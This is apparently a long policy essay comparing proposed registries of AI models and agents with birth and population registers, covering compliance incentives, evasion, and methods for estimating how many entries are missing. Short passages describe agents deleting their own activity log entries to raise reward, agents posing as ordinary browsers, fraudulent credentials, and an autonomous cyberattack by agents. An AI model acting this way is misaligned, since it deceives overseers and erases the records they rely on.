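Nearby offices aren't always enough to get people to register. Nigeria offers digital registration in more than 6,000 of its 8,809 wards, according to allAfrica's *14.5m Children Registered As Nigeria Pushes for Legal Identity for Every Child* (2026). But the chairman of the country's population commission said in August 2026 that only about 40 percent of births get registered, according to allAfrica's *Only 40 Percent of Nigerian Births Registered* (2026). Salisbury's figure for 2021 is 43 percent. The commission rolled out its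 fully digital system nationwide only in July 2026, so it's too early to call the system a failure. Salisbury also reports that Lagos state registered only 2 percent of deaths, perhaps because a death certificate does little for a family with no pension or bank account to settle.

Frontier laboratories will know about their duties. The people most like Rehema are those who fine-tune models at home or in small firms, and a registry that covered them would need to come to them. Hugging Face could put the registrar's questions on its model upload page and forward the answers, so that developers could publish and register in one visit. This would miss developers who never publish, just as registration at clinics misses mothers who never go to one.

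### A trial in Zimbabwe

The terms of the inequality are hard to separate using historical records, because hospitals, penalties and pensions all arrived within a few decades of each other. An experiment can separate them better. Laura Robertson and colleagues ran one in Manicaland, in eastern Zimbabwe, and published it in the *Lancet* in 2013. The journal also published a commentary, *Cash-transfer programmes in developing countries* (Gilmour, Hamakawa and Shibuya, 2013).

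The researchers chose ten sites and divided each into three clusters. They drew lots from a hat to decide which cluster would get cash without conditions, which would get cash with conditions, and which would get no cash. Eligible households had children and met at least one other criterion: they were among the poorest fifth, cared for an orphan or someone disabled or chronically ill, or had a head under 18. The unconditional group had 1,525 households, the conditional group 1,319 and the control group 1,199. All three groups could attend parenting classes and received maize seed and fertiliser.

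*Acceptability of conditions in a community-led cash transfer programme* (Skovdal, Robertson and colleagues, 2013) describes a programme that paid each household $18 every two months, plus $4 per child for up to three children. Families in the conditional group were supposed to get birth certificates for their children, keep vaccinations up to date, visit a growth-monitoring clinic twice a year, keep school attendance above 90 percent and attend parenting classes.

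Compared with the control group, the share of children under five with a birth certificate rose by 16.4 percentage points in the conditional group (95 percent confidence interval 7.8 to 25.0) and by 1.5 points in the unconditional group (−7.1 to 10.1). Cash alone may not have increased registration, even though it made the fees easier to afford.

The programme hardly threatened families with losing the money, so fear of a cut is unlikely to be the explanation. A household that didn't comply had six months' grace, then got a "compliance buddy", a local volunteer who helped it meet the conditions. After another four months it could lose 10 percent of the payment, or $3 at most. Payments ran from January 2010 to January 2011, which left about two months in which the cut could apply, and no household lost anything.

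Some families may have expected worse than the rules provided for. A likelier reason is that someone asked to see the documents at every payment and a neighbour helped the families who didn't have them. Families didn't seem to resent the conditions, and about 92 percent of the households that faced them called them appropriate.

Evidence from other countries is thin. Transfer Project's *Cash Transfers in Africa* (2025) describes two reviews that seem to disagree. In one, cash raised birth registration in Lesotho but not in Kenya, Zambia or Zimbabwe. In the other, it raised registration in Kenya, Lesotho, Malawi and Zimbabwe, by between 1.5 and 37 percentage points. The reviews probably differ on Zimbabwe because the second included payments with conditions. The lowest figure, 1.5 points, also matches the estimate for unconditional cash in Manicaland, Zimbabwe, where the true effect could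 easily be zero.

In the trial, orphans were less likely than other children to have a registered birth, according to *Effects of cash transfers on Children’s health and social protection*, which used data on 5,331 children aged 6 to 17. The person with the most reason to register them had died, and the necessary papers may have been lost too. AI models will be in a similar position when their developers close down, because the company with the most reason to register them will be gone and its records may be lost.

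The trial suggests that a routine request could matter more than a heavy fine for an AI registry. A cloud company or an insurer could ask a developer for its registration number at each renewal and explain how to get one. Large developers with things to hide differ from poor families in Manicaland, so the effect won't be the same size.

### Public bodies with a duty and no fine

Britain and the Netherlands have asked their own officials to list the algorithms they use, with no fine for those who don't. In Britain, public bodies fill in a form, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which covers what a tool does, how it works and who is responsible for it. In February 2024 the government announced that central departments would have to use it, as a matter of policy and not by statute.

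In late November 2024, the *Guardian* reported that no department had registered a tool since the announcement. The government published a batch of records the next month, and the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee counted 33 in January 2025. Nobody had a list of all the tools in use, so it was impossible to calculate what share of them had been registered.

The Dutch figures are more useful because auditors counted the AI systems. The Netherlands opened a public algorithm register in December 2022. In October 2024 its Court of Audit reported that 70 central government organisations were using or trying out 433 AI systems, and that only 5 percent of those systems, about 22, were in the register. The comparison is a little harsh, since registration was not yet a legal requirement and the government was prioritising high-risk systems. Both countries' registers have grown since these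 counts.

An official who fills in one of these forms spends an afternoon on it and risks questions from journalists, while her department keeps its tool and its budget even if she leaves the form blank. The batch of British forms from December 2024 suggests that embarrassment can serve as a penalty, but only while newspapers stay interested.

English registrars in the 1840s recorded more than 90 percent of births, even though parents faced no real penalty for failing to register them. The registrars went looking for births and earned money for each one they recorded. Dutch auditors likewise went looking for AI systems by asking 70 organisations what they were running, but they did so for a report, and their findings did not automatically become register entries.

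### Making buyers check

Hadfield would give developers a reason to register their models by requiring customers to check the registration. Employers face penalties if they don't check that a new worker may legally work in the country, and banks face them if they open an account for a business without checking that it exists. Companies would likewise face penalties for buying a model, or a service built on one, without checking the model's registration, so thousands of buyers would help the state monitor developers.

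Under McKernon and colleagues' proposal, the registrar would give each model on its public list an identifier and issue the developer a digital certificate, which would work like the padlock a web browser shows for a secure site. Buyers would have 6 to 12 months after the registry opened to learn the rules. Their fines would depend on how much they used the model and, for large organisations, on turnover. The duty would apply only to models that had to be on the registry.

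The largest factor in a developer's decision to register is what it would lose by not registering. McKernon and colleagues cite Pfizer's $2.3 billion fine in 2009 for promoting drugs for uses outside their registration, which came to 4.6 percent of its turnover. A developer whose customers refused to buy an unregistered model would lose all its sales of that model in the country, a loss that would make the $10,000 cost of a form trivial.

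Buyers, like developers, weigh what they stand to lose, so their checks will work only if buying an unregistered model would lose them more than refusing it. Suppose an unregistered model would save a retailer $20,000 a year. If the chance of an inspection is 5 percent and the fine is $100,000, the expected penalty is $5,000, and the retailer buys the model. A bank would probably refuse, because its regulator already inspects it and can impose penalties worse than a fine. Checks by buyers will therefore work best where a regulator already supervises the buyer.

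Buyers must also know which model they are buying. A retailer usually buys a customer-service product, and the product's maker may switch the underlying model without telling anyone. McKernon and colleagues expect suppliers to guarantee in their contracts that their models are registered or don't need to be. The buyer would keep this guarantee on file, much as an American factory owner in 1917 kept a child's age certificate.

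The second half of the guarantee is weak. A buyer can look up a registration number, but it can't measure how much computing power went into training a model, so it can't check a developer's claim that its model is below the threshold. The registrar could partly solve this by issuing exemption certificates to developers who ask for them, but that would add paperwork for the small firms the threshold was meant to spare.

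#### Foreign buyers

Hadfield counts the check's reach over foreign developers as an advantage, since they would have to register to sell in the country. The check can reach them even if the market is small. A developer that makes $2 million a year and earns 1 percent of it there has $20,000 at stake, so it would still spend $10,000 on the form. But a developer that feared for its trade secrets, or thought the registrar might suspend its model, would see far more than $10,000 at risk in registering and might leave a small market.

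The check does not affect a domestic developer that sells only abroad, because its customers are subject to other governments' rules. A multinational could also buy an unregistered model through a subsidiary in a country without the rule and share the results with its other offices. If countries recognised each other's registrations and required the same check, developers and buyers would have fewer places to avoid it.

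#### Open weights

A developer that gives its weights away may earn nothing from the companies that download them, and so lose nothing when they have to stop using the model. The duty to check then falls on people who can't make the developer register it. A small manufacturer that had built its stock system on an unregistered open model would have to replace the model or break the law. Hadfield leaves open whether a business should have to check a model it downloads for internal use, saying it depends on the risks.

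One remedy would be to let anyone who relies on a model register it with whatever they know, as with America's delayed birth certificates. This would also cover orphaned models. The entries would contain little information, because a user can report a model's size from its files but not what data its developer trained it on. It would be better to apply the rule to cloud companies that rent out access to open models, since there are fewer of them and they have paying customers to lose.

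#### Internal use and the general public

A company that uses its own model to write its software or trade shares has no buyer to check its registration. It gains nothing from registering, and outsiders are unlikely to catch it if it doesn't, so the government has to rely on inspections, fines and employees willing to report their employer. New York's registration duty does cover such a company. A buyer-side rule could reach it only through its suppliers, for example by requiring cloud companies to ask for a registration number before renting out enough chips for a very large training run.

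Ordinary users are the other gap. McKernon and colleagues don't want to prosecute people for using an unregistered chatbot, and think the check would work best between businesses. They would put pressure on the companies that make phones, search engines and other software, which would then demand guarantees from their suppliers. A free chatbot on its own website, paid for by advertising, has no such company between it and its users, although its advertisers might be willing to demand guarantees if the law required it.

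Hadfield would apply the same check to agents, requiring anyone who deals with an agent to verify its registration. Shops would be poor enforcers because turning away an unregistered agent would lose them a sale, a problem government offices don't have. If Estonia's tax board refused to deal with software that had no agent code, Mari would have a good reason to get one before the next tax season, unless she kept letting the agent log in as her.

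## Evasion, and estimating how many are missing

A user might let an agent log in as her because registering it is a nuisance. Someone who runs a hundred agents to place fraudulent orders would avoid registering them because an entry would lead the police to him. A shorter form or a reminder may bring in people who neglect to register, but it won't bring in people who evade registration because being listed would harm them. A more accurate register gives evaders a stronger reason to stay off it.

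### China's unregistered children

Parents in China have strong reasons to register a child, because a person without an entry in the household register (*hukou*) has no access to public education, reimbursement for healthcare or other welfare benefits (China Daily, 2015). Yet the 2010 census found about 13 million people with no *hukou*, roughly 1 percent of the population.

Most of them were missing because their parents had hidden their births to avoid a fee that could be very large. From about 1980 the government limited many couples to one child, and parents who exceeded their limit owed the fee. Under national rules issued in 2002, provinces based it on average local income and adjusted it to the family's own income. Caixin's *Going the Last Mile on Hukou Reform* (2016) cites a finding by the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's main planning agency, that 60 percent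 of unregistered people were born in breach of the one-child rule, which comes to nearly 8 million people.

In 1988 China's national government told local offices not to make registration depend on birth-planning papers, but by 2014 more than twenty provinces and cities were doing so anyway, and some demanded payment first. Local officials also had a reason to leave children out, because their superiors judged them partly on how few births exceeded the quota. Xinhua's *China working to register 'black' citizens* (2016) acknowledged that local authorities may have refused to register some children and that some parents may have stayed away for fear of punishment. The state news agency also listed among the unregistered people with no birth certificate, children born outside marriage and orphans whose adoption was never official. Many of these people probably had no wish to hide but faced an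 obstacle at the registration office.

A register that triggers a penalty therefore misses the people the penalty is aimed at, and it makes the policy look more successful than it is because births that break the rule go uncounted. The South China Morning Post reports that John Kennedy and Shi Yaojiang compared the number of children born in 1990 with the number of 20-year-olds in 2010 and found about 4 million more people in the later count. Few people move to China at that age, so most of the 4 million must have already been in the country but not counted. They included about 1 million more women than men, partly because some parents had left a daughter unregistered so that they could try for a son.

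Before China's 2010 census, the government promised not to pass census information to the family planning offices as a basis for fines. The census recorded over 70 percent more people with no settled *hukou* than in 2000. Part of the rise may reflect a real increase, but some families had probably decided it was now safe to answer.

The government then separated registration from the fine. The National Health Commission's *State Council urges registration of 'hukou-less' citizens* (2016) describes an order, published on 14 January 2016, that forbade officials to set any preconditions for registration. A child born in breach of the one-child rule could now register with a birth certificate and either parent's *hukou*, according to Quartz's *China keeps finding millions of people who never officially existed*. The fine survived until 2021, but officials could no longer demand it before they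 registered the child. By the end of 2019 more than 13 million unregistered people had gained a *hukou*, according to the Ministry of Public Security. That is about as many unregistered people as the census had found, although nobody has published a figure for those still missing. China also began to allow all couples a second child in January 2016, so the order was not the only change.

New York's AI registry has a small version of the same flaw. Its daily fine grows until a late developer files, so a developer that comes forward gives the state the evidence to collect the whole amount. A large laboratory could easily pay that, but a similar rule for small firms would encourage those that missed the deadline to keep quiet. Waiving the fine for late filers who come forward unprompted would be a cheap remedy.

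An AI registrar can't copy the whole Chinese order, however. The children had done nothing wrong, and registering them put nobody in danger. A developer is responsible for its model, and the state may want to know about the model in order to impose duties on the developer. McKernon and colleagues propose separating registration from licensing, which would reduce the burden of being listed. But if later laws attach heavy duties to every listed model, developers will have as much reason to avoid the list as if those duties had applied from the start.

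### Ways to stay off an AI registry

The EU's AI Act shows how much can depend on a listing. *Beyond Training* (2026) explains that the Act presumes a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", which brings additional obligations. A developer could try to avoid duties like these by staying below the threshold, claiming a milder category, moving abroad, keeping the model in-house or releasing it without a named owner. There is little evidence that developers do any of this on purpose.

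**Staying below a compute threshold.** Researchers have identified several ways to build a highly capable model with less training compute than lawmakers expected, but there is no public evidence that a developer has used one to avoid registering. The best-known model built with less compute came from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In 2025 a European Commission spokesperson told the law firm Pinsent Masons that DeepSeek had shown that developers could reach frontier capabilities with less compute. DeepSeek had a reason unrelated to registration, since it lacked access to the computing power its rivals had.

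Other developers don't seem to be keeping their models below the EU threshold. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that observers expected tens of models to exceed it in the coming months. The Commission had not committed to updating the threshold.

If developers started evading a threshold, the reported figures might show it. French labour law adds duties when a firm reaches 50 employees, and suspiciously many French firms have 49. A cluster of models reported at just under 10^25 operations would be a similar hint, but it would be visible only if developers reported honestly, and many don't publish the figure at all.

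**Filing under a milder category.** The AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission advises that the rules for AI systems and general-purpose models apply to them, with additional requirements for high-risk agents. A provider therefore has an incentive to classify its agent as lower-risk. No published case shows a provider misclassifying an agent to escape a duty. A wrong classification would not by itself prove evasion. As with the wrong licences on Hugging Face, carelessness and dishonesty can produce the same false entry.

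**Moving abroad.** No large developer is known to have moved to avoid a registry. Moving offices would achieve little under New York's law, which also covers models deployed in the state. Agents are a more serious concern because software can move more easily than a company. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) warn that very strict limits on agents' access to payments could drive agents to less regulated financial systems, including cryptocurrencies, but they don't report a case of this.

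**Keeping a model internal.** A registry that begins at release would miss models that developers use only in-house. Companies also hold models back for other reasons, such as cost, security and unfinished testing, so an outsider would struggle to prove that a company was avoiding registration, and nobody seems to have done so yet.

**Releasing without a named owner.** There is more evidence on this form of evasion, though it is mostly about agents that are hard to recognise, not agents with no owner. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 prominent agents, all from identifiable developers. It found no documentation that 21 of them disclose by default that they are AI. Only 7 publish stable technical details that a website could use to verify them, and 6 present themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser. Their makers may only want the agents to work on sites that block bots,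 but a website needs to recognise an agent before it can ask for its registration.

Agents might also evade records on their own initiative. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) cites a study in which agents deleted entries from their own activity logs, sometimes without being asked, when doing so raised their reward. Population registers have no equivalent, because newborns can't remove their own birth records.

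### The argument that bad actors won't register

People who oppose registries often say that criminals will ignore them. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. A registry is worth having only if it helps officials deal with dangerous actors.
2. Dangerous actors won't register.
3. Officials learn nothing useful about anyone who doesn't register.

If all three are true, a registry burdens honest people for no benefit.

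Besides guarding against dangerous actors, a registry helps officials warn people who have built on a faulty model and find the company responsible for an accident. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu give the recent example of a cyberattack on Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents carried out autonomously. Investigators eventually traced the agents to OpenAI, which is the kind of company that would register.

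People who plan to do harm from the start mostly won't register. Arbel and colleagues add that a deceptive agent might present a fraudulent credential, so some bad actors will be on the list under a false name. But many criminals will use a registered developer's model instead of building their own, and the developer's customer records may help the police. Others will register honestly and turn to crime later, when the registrar already has their address.

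Most of the disagreement is about whether officials learn anything from a missing entry. Supporters of registration say that an unregistered agent or model will stand out. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (Carnegie Endowment, 2023) proposed a ban on unregistered models, which would make the missing entry an offence. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu compare an agent's identifier to a licence plate. Police notice a car without plates because nearly every other car has them, and because anyone can see where the plate should be.

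A missing entry is stronger evidence of fraud when more honest people register. Suppose 10,000 agents apply to a bank for accounts, and 100 of them, all unregistered, belong to fraudsters.

| Honest agents that are registered | Honest agents without an entry | Fraudsters without an entry | Fraudsters' share of the unregistered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5,940 | 100 | 1.7% |
| 90% | 990 | 100 | 9% |
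| 99% | 99 | 100 | 50% |

At 40 percent registration, refusing every unregistered agent would annoy almost 6,000 honest customers, so the bank probably wouldn't do it. At 99 percent, there would be few enough unregistered agents for the bank to investigate them all. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) makes a related argument for requiring registration from the outset. It argues that registration reduces harm more as the registered share rises, and that the share falls for as long as people can deploy agents without registering them.

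Someone also has to check that an agent is registered, and a shop that would lose a sale may prefer not to. Arbel and colleagues point out that some people never get the chance to check, such as a pedestrian hit by a vehicle that an AI was driving. The platforms that agents work through are better placed to do it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that platforms might require every agent to be tied to a legal person, partly to stop one operator from posing as many. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu would concentrate the requirement on consequential actions, such as opening a bank account, renting AI chips or synthesising biological materials. A criminal who needs none of these would still avoid the requirement.

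Finally, the person checking must be able to tell that an entry ought to exist. A website would mistake the agents that look like Chrome for people, so it wouldn't know to look for an entry. If the law exempts small models, a buyer can't tell whether an unregistered model is exempt or illegal.

The argument therefore works against a voluntary registry that few honest people join and nobody consults. It is much weaker against a compulsory one that banks and cloud companies check, but even that registry will be missing some of the most dangerous entries, so its keepers need to estimate how many.

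### Estimating the total from two lists

Statisticians can estimate how many people are missing from a list by comparing it with another list of the same population. The method, called dual-system estimation, began as a way to count wild animals. According to *Generating contingency tables with fixed marginal probabilities and dependence structures* (2023), its first use in official statistics was to estimate coverage errors in the 1950 US census.

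Suppose a registry holds 800 agents. The logs of some large online platforms show 500, and 400 agents appear in both places. The registry therefore includes 400 of the 500 agents in the logs, or 80 percent. If the logs are a fair sample of all agents, the registry should also include about 80 percent of all agents. Since 80 percent of 1,000 is 800, there should be about 1,000 agents. In general:

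**estimated total = first list × second list ÷ number on both lists**

| | In the platform logs | Not in the logs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the registry | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| Not in the registry | 100 | 100 (estimated) | 200 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Officials can count every group except the agents on neither list. The formula estimates their number on the assumption that the platforms log the same share of unregistered agents as of registered ones, which here is half.

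If another 200 agents have owners who avoid both the registry and the platforms, there are really 1,200 agents, and the registry is only 67 percent complete. The officials could not detect this from their data, because both lists and their overlap stay the same and the formula still gives 1,000 agents and 80 percent completeness.

The estimate is wrong because it assumes independence, meaning that being on one list doesn't change the chance of being on the other. This was true before the evaders were included. With them, the platforms log half of the registered agents but only a quarter of the unregistered ones (100 of 400). *On the estimation of population size* (2017) describes how a common cause can keep the same person off both lists. The estimated total is then too low, and the register looks more complete than it is. The Chinese families who hid a child from the registration office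 for fear of a fine had the same reason to hide her from a census taker. The 2010 promise helped because it weakened the link between the two omissions.

If the platforms instead watched unregistered agents more closely, the overlap would be too small and the estimate too high. The two lists alone aren't enough to tell whether the estimate is too high or too low.

*Naive linkage error corrected dual system estimation* (2020), from a project funded by Britain's Office for National Statistics, sets out the other conditions. The population must not change between the two lists, the chance of being listed must be the same for everyone on at least one of them, neither list may contain spurious entries or duplicates, and the statistician must match every entry correctly. Agents strain all of them:

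- If the registry dates from January and the logs from June, many agents will have come and gone, so the overlap shrinks and the estimate rises.
- If 50 of the 400 matches fail because an agent uses a different name on a platform, the formula gives 1,143 agents, and the registry looks 70 percent complete when it is really 80.
- If the registry also contains 200 entries for agents that never ran, its length is 1,000 and the formula gives 1,250 agents.

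Spurious entries can outnumber real ones. ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents on blockchains, lets anyone add an entry. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) classified 49.5 percent of the registrations as empty, 47.0 percent as near-identical templates that hardly anyone revisited, and only 0.9 percent as genuine agents. A population estimate based on the raw list would count mostly placeholders.

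Statisticians can reduce some of these errors by dividing the population into groups and estimating each one separately. For people, they use age, sex and region. An AI registrar could separate shopping agents from coding agents, since platforms may log the two at different rates. But the registrar can't put evaders in their own group, because nobody knows which agents they are.

### Adding a third list

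A third list can reveal evaders if it records something they can't easily avoid. Suppose banks have records of one in ten of the 1,200 agents, and evaders' agents are as likely to appear in them as any others. Of the 900 agents on the registry or in the logs, 90 would appear in the bank records. So would 30 agents that are on neither list. The officials had expected about 10, so they would know that something was wrong.

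They could then treat the 900 known agents as one list and the 120 agents in the bank records as another. Ninety agents appear on both lists, so the estimate is 900 × 120 ÷ 90 = 1,200, which is the true total. If evaders used banks half as often as everyone else, the bank records would contain 110 agents and the estimate would be 1,100. If evaders never used banks, the estimate would fall back to 1,000. A third list helps only to the extent that it includes the evaders.

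Statisticians have more formal ways to use three or more lists. Two lists produce three groups that can be counted, while three lists produce seven, which is enough to estimate how strongly each pair of lists is related instead of assuming that they are unrelated. The usual models must still assume there is no further connection among all three lists at once, and the data can't test that assumption.

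Theodoro tested the method on AI agents by estimating how many actions they took, such as sending a message or changing a record, when the logs were incomplete. The test system had two sets of logs and a third source that recorded what had changed by the end. Theodoro replayed recorded sessions, simultaneously shut down the components that forwarded the two sets of logs, and compared the estimates with a complete ledger withheld from the method. In the main test, the estimated range contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. Another 23 runs were excluded because of integrity problems. Counting them as failures would lower the result to 269 of 300, which is too close to the study's 90 percent standard to pass.

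When Theodoro used only the two sets of logs, the range contained the true number in 10 of the 277 runs. The logs had failed together, so each set recorded little of what the other had missed. The record of the end state was more useful because it didn't depend on the components that had failed. A registrar should likewise prefer a list based on what agents do, such as payments or purchases of computing power, to another list that their owners choose to join.

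The method also failed without warning in a simulation where the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that the end-state record couldn't capture. The range contained the true value only 19 percent of the time, yet it was barely wider than before. Theodoro concludes that people have to judge whether the method is safe by examining how the logs are produced, because the estimate doesn't reveal such failures.

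### Second lists for AI

Several lists of models and agents already exist, though nobody compiled them to check a registry.

| Possible second list | What it covers | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' customer records | Large training runs, and agents on rented computers | Developers with their own data centres |
| Platform logs | Agents that visit a site | Agents that pass for people |
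| Public catalogues of models and agents | Products that anyone can use | Internal and private systems |
| Public lists of agent tools | Tools and the companies that publish them | Private tools, and the agents themselves |
| Incident lists | Agents involved in known failures or attacks | Harm that nobody reports |

The public catalogues are the easiest lists to get but the least useful for finding evaders. *AgentPulse* (2026) finds candidates by scanning GitHub and OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, every six hours, but it includes only publicly available agents that have left some public trace. A developer who hides from the registry will avoid leaving such a trace, so the registry and the catalogue would miss the same agents.

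*How are AI agents used?* (2026) collected 177,000 agent tools from public lists of servers. Registered companies had published only 8,469 of the tools, about 5 percent, but their servers accounted for 45 million of 78 million downloads. A registry that listed only these companies' tools could therefore miss about 95 percent of tools and still cover more than half of downloads. An estimate of completeness needs to specify whether it measures the share of tools or the share of downloads.

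Incident lists can include agents whose owners would rather stay hidden, because victims can report the agents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) warns that its counts depend on who publishes reports. One independent research site supplies its largest block of records, and companies with good disclosure programmes look worse than those that disclose nothing. The registry also gives a malware campaign one record, however many agents were involved. Officials could use such a list to look for individual unregistered agents, but not as a fair sample of all agents.

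Cloud records are probably the best second list for models, since a large training run needs a great deal of computing power. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that companies that operate or monitor computing facilities may be able to verify training compute from outside. A developer could still avoid these records by using its own data centre or one in another country. A government would also need legal power to see the cloud companies' records and a way to match a customer's computing job to a named model.

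For frontier models, though, the numbers are too small for the formula to work well. If a registry held 8 models, cloud records showed 5 large training runs and 4 appeared in both, the estimate would be 10 models. With 3 matches it would be 13, and with 5 it would be 8. With so few runs to check, officials would do better to ask the cloud company who paid for the unmatched one.

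## How records go out of date

A complete list of the agents in use on one day would be inaccurate a month later, because some agents would have stopped running and few of their owners would have told the registrar. Population registrars have the same problem when people leave the country without telling them.

### People who leave without saying so

People gain a lot by joining a population register but almost nothing by leaving it. Newcomers to Sweden register because they need a personal number for everyday things like banking and housing. Emigrants are required to report their departure, but many don't. Brown, Matechou and colleagues (2026), in *A capture-recapture hidden Markov model framework for register-based inference of population size*, attribute this to ignorance of the rule and a lack of incentive to follow it.

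Swedish registrars hear of emigrations later than of births and deaths, if at all. Over-coverage, the registration of people who no longer live in the country, is at most about 0.5 percent of the population, but probably much higher among people born outside the Nordic countries.

Even a small surplus can distort statistics about migrants. An emigrant who is still on the list can't die or have a child in Sweden, so death and birth rates come out too low. When Monti and colleagues corrected for this in 2020, estimated death rates among migrants aged 20 to 30 in Sweden were up to 2.5 times as high.

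Germany's 2011 and 2022 censuses both found fewer people than its statisticians had estimated. Between censuses, they update the last count with the births, deaths and moves that local offices record. The 2011 census found 80.2 million people, about 1.5 million fewer than this running total. The statisticians reset the total, but by the 2022 census it was again too high, by about 1.4 million. *The Illusion of an Automated German Census* (Schnell and Weiand, 2026) attributes most of the surplus entries in the local registers to people who emigrated, or moved to another town, without deregistering. Together these registers held 85.5 million records for the 2022 census, which put the population at 82.7 million. Some of the difference is probably due to people with entries in two towns.

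In a more extreme case in 2010, officials in Tokyo had been trying to visit a man recorded as 111 years old when police found that he had been dead for about thirty years. His family had collected pension money during that time. Japan's Justice Ministry then checked the country's family registers and found some 234,000 people who would have been at least 100 and had no known address. Many had probably died in the war or emigrated, leaving nobody to report the death. In Norway, 115 of the registered residents whom statisticians believed to have left by January 2023 were over 100 years old. If an emigrant never reports leaving, the registrar won't hear of his death either, and he can stay on the register indefinitely.

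From the early eighteenth century, imperial Russia charged a poll tax on every male serf listed at the last count, called a revision. Landowners had a strong reason to report deaths, but revisions came about fifteen years apart on average, and serfs who died in between stayed taxable until the next one. A registrar therefore needs a way to act quickly on reported departures, as well as a reason for people to report them.

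### Looking for signs of life

Officials who don't hear about a departure can still notice that someone has stopped appearing in other records, such as tax or health data. Signs of life are traces in those records that show a registered person is still present. Official statisticians in Sweden, Norway, Finland and Italy have used them.

In *Identification of Unregistered Emigration in the Norwegian Population Register*, Nergård and Krokedal of Norway's statistics office tried three versions of the method on the roughly 4.57 million residents aged 15 or over in January 2023. Each version adds a condition to the one before it.

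| The statisticians presume that a resident has left if he or she | Residents flagged |
|---|---|
| had no personal income in the previous year | 99,199 |
| and belonged to a household with too little income to live on, or to one that looked like unrelated families at one address | 44,068 |
| and left no trace in records of births, marriages, moves, jobs, education or benefits | 20,175 |

Nearly half of the people with no income were under 18, and most of them were living with their parents and going to school. The condition about unrelated families covers emigrants whose home has new occupants. The register then lists both families at one address, and the newcomers' income would make the emigrants appear to have something to live on.

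The strictest version of the method estimates over-coverage, meaning people who are still registered but no longer live in the country, at 0.44 percent of residents aged 15 or over and 2.29 percent of immigrants. Nergård and Krokedal checked the method by following the 23,570 people it had flagged for January 2022. During that year the registrar struck off about 7,500 of them, and about 12,000 still showed no activity. The other 4,000 or so, about one in six, appeared in some record, so they had either come back or never left. The method had also missed about half of the roughly 14,000 residents the registrar struck off in 2022 through its own checks.

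Checking records for signs of life misses some people who have emigrated, partly because those signs can continue after they leave. A worker who leaves Norway may receive holiday pay the following year, since employers calculate it from the previous year's wages, and so she appears to still live there. Brown and colleagues call such records false positives and have built a statistical model that allows for them, as well as for residents who leave no trace in the records and emigrants who later return.

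The registrar can act on this kind of evidence by striking the person off. Norway registered nearly 34,000 emigrations in 2023, and in about 12,000 of them the registrar had decided that the resident was gone. In 2021 the share of such cases was 47 percent. The registrar applies strict criteria because a resident struck off by mistake can suffer for it. Statisticians can be less strict because they leave the entry alone and exclude the person from their totals, so a mistake affects only a published figure. An AI registrar could likewise leave a silent agent out of the published totals well before cancelling its entry.

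Germany plans to use signs of life in place of a population survey in its 2031 census. Officials would look for each registered person in ten other registers and count any contact in the year before the census as a sign of life. Schnell and Weiand doubt that these registers are adequate for this. By their estimates, the largest covers about 77 percent of the population and the smallest about 1 percent. Only the family benefits register covers children, and the driving licence register has no addresses and records few events.

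Many of the German registers also lack a common identity number, so officials may have to match people by name and date of birth. Schnell and Weiand simulated this with 80 million invented residents. In some plausible scenarios, the computer failed to match 500,000 to a million people per register who were in fact there. A resident whom the computer fails to match looks exactly like one who has left. Likewise, an agent that used another name on a platform would appear to be gone.

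### Estonia's residency index

Estonia's registers do share an identity number, and its statisticians have built a simple algorithm that uses signs of life. They needed one because in 2011 they had three figures for the population. The population register listed 1,365,000 residents, the total carried forward from the 2000 census was 1,330,000, and the new census had counted 1,295,000. The census had missed people and the register had kept people who had left, so the true figure was somewhere between theirs.

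Maasing, Tiit and Vähi (2017), in *Residency index*, describe what the statisticians now do each year for about 1.5 million people who might live in the country:

1. They give an index of 1 to anyone who was born in Estonia or immigrated during the past year, and 0 to anyone who died or reported leaving.
2. For everybody else, they check which registers recorded some activity during the past year. Each of those registers supplies one sign of life. According to *On provision of UK neighbourhood population statistics beyond 2021* (2021), the signs include dental care, a digital prescription, a change of vehicle and a prison visit.
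3. They multiply each sign by a weight and add up the results to get a total, X.
4. They calculate the new index from the formula below, cutting off anything under 0 or over 1.
5. They count the person as a resident if the index is at least 0.7.

**index this year = 0.8 × index last year + 0.2 × X last year**

The weights depend on how well each sign separates residents from people who have left. Suppose 40 percent of definite residents pick up a digital prescription in a year, but only 2 percent of definite non-residents do. The ratio is 20, and the weight is based on its natural logarithm, 3.0. If 10 percent of residents and 5 percent of non-residents change a vehicle, the ratio is 2 and the logarithm 0.7, so a prescription counts for about four times as much as a vehicle. A sign that emigrants show as often as residents would get a weight of zero. The statisticians then scale all the weights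 so that the average total is the same as it would be if each sign counted as 1.

The numbers 0.8, 0.2 and 0.7 come from rules that Maasing and colleagues chose in advance. A definite resident should keep that status through one year without any signs but lose it after two. A definite non-resident who shows one sign a year should become a resident only in the sixth year, while one who shows five in a single year should become a resident at once. (With these numbers four are enough. The average for residents is 4.3.)

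Suppose Jaan, who has an index of 1 for 2024, moves to Ireland that January and tells nobody. He leaves no trace in Estonia for two years, then sees a dentist in Tallinn on holiday in 2026. Suppose also that a dental visit has a weight of 1.

| Index for | Signs of life in the year before | Calculation | Index | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | None | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 | 0.80 | Resident |
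| 2026 | None | 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0 | 0.64 | Non-resident |
| 2027 | One dental visit | 0.8 × 0.64 + 0.2 × 1 | 0.71 | Resident |

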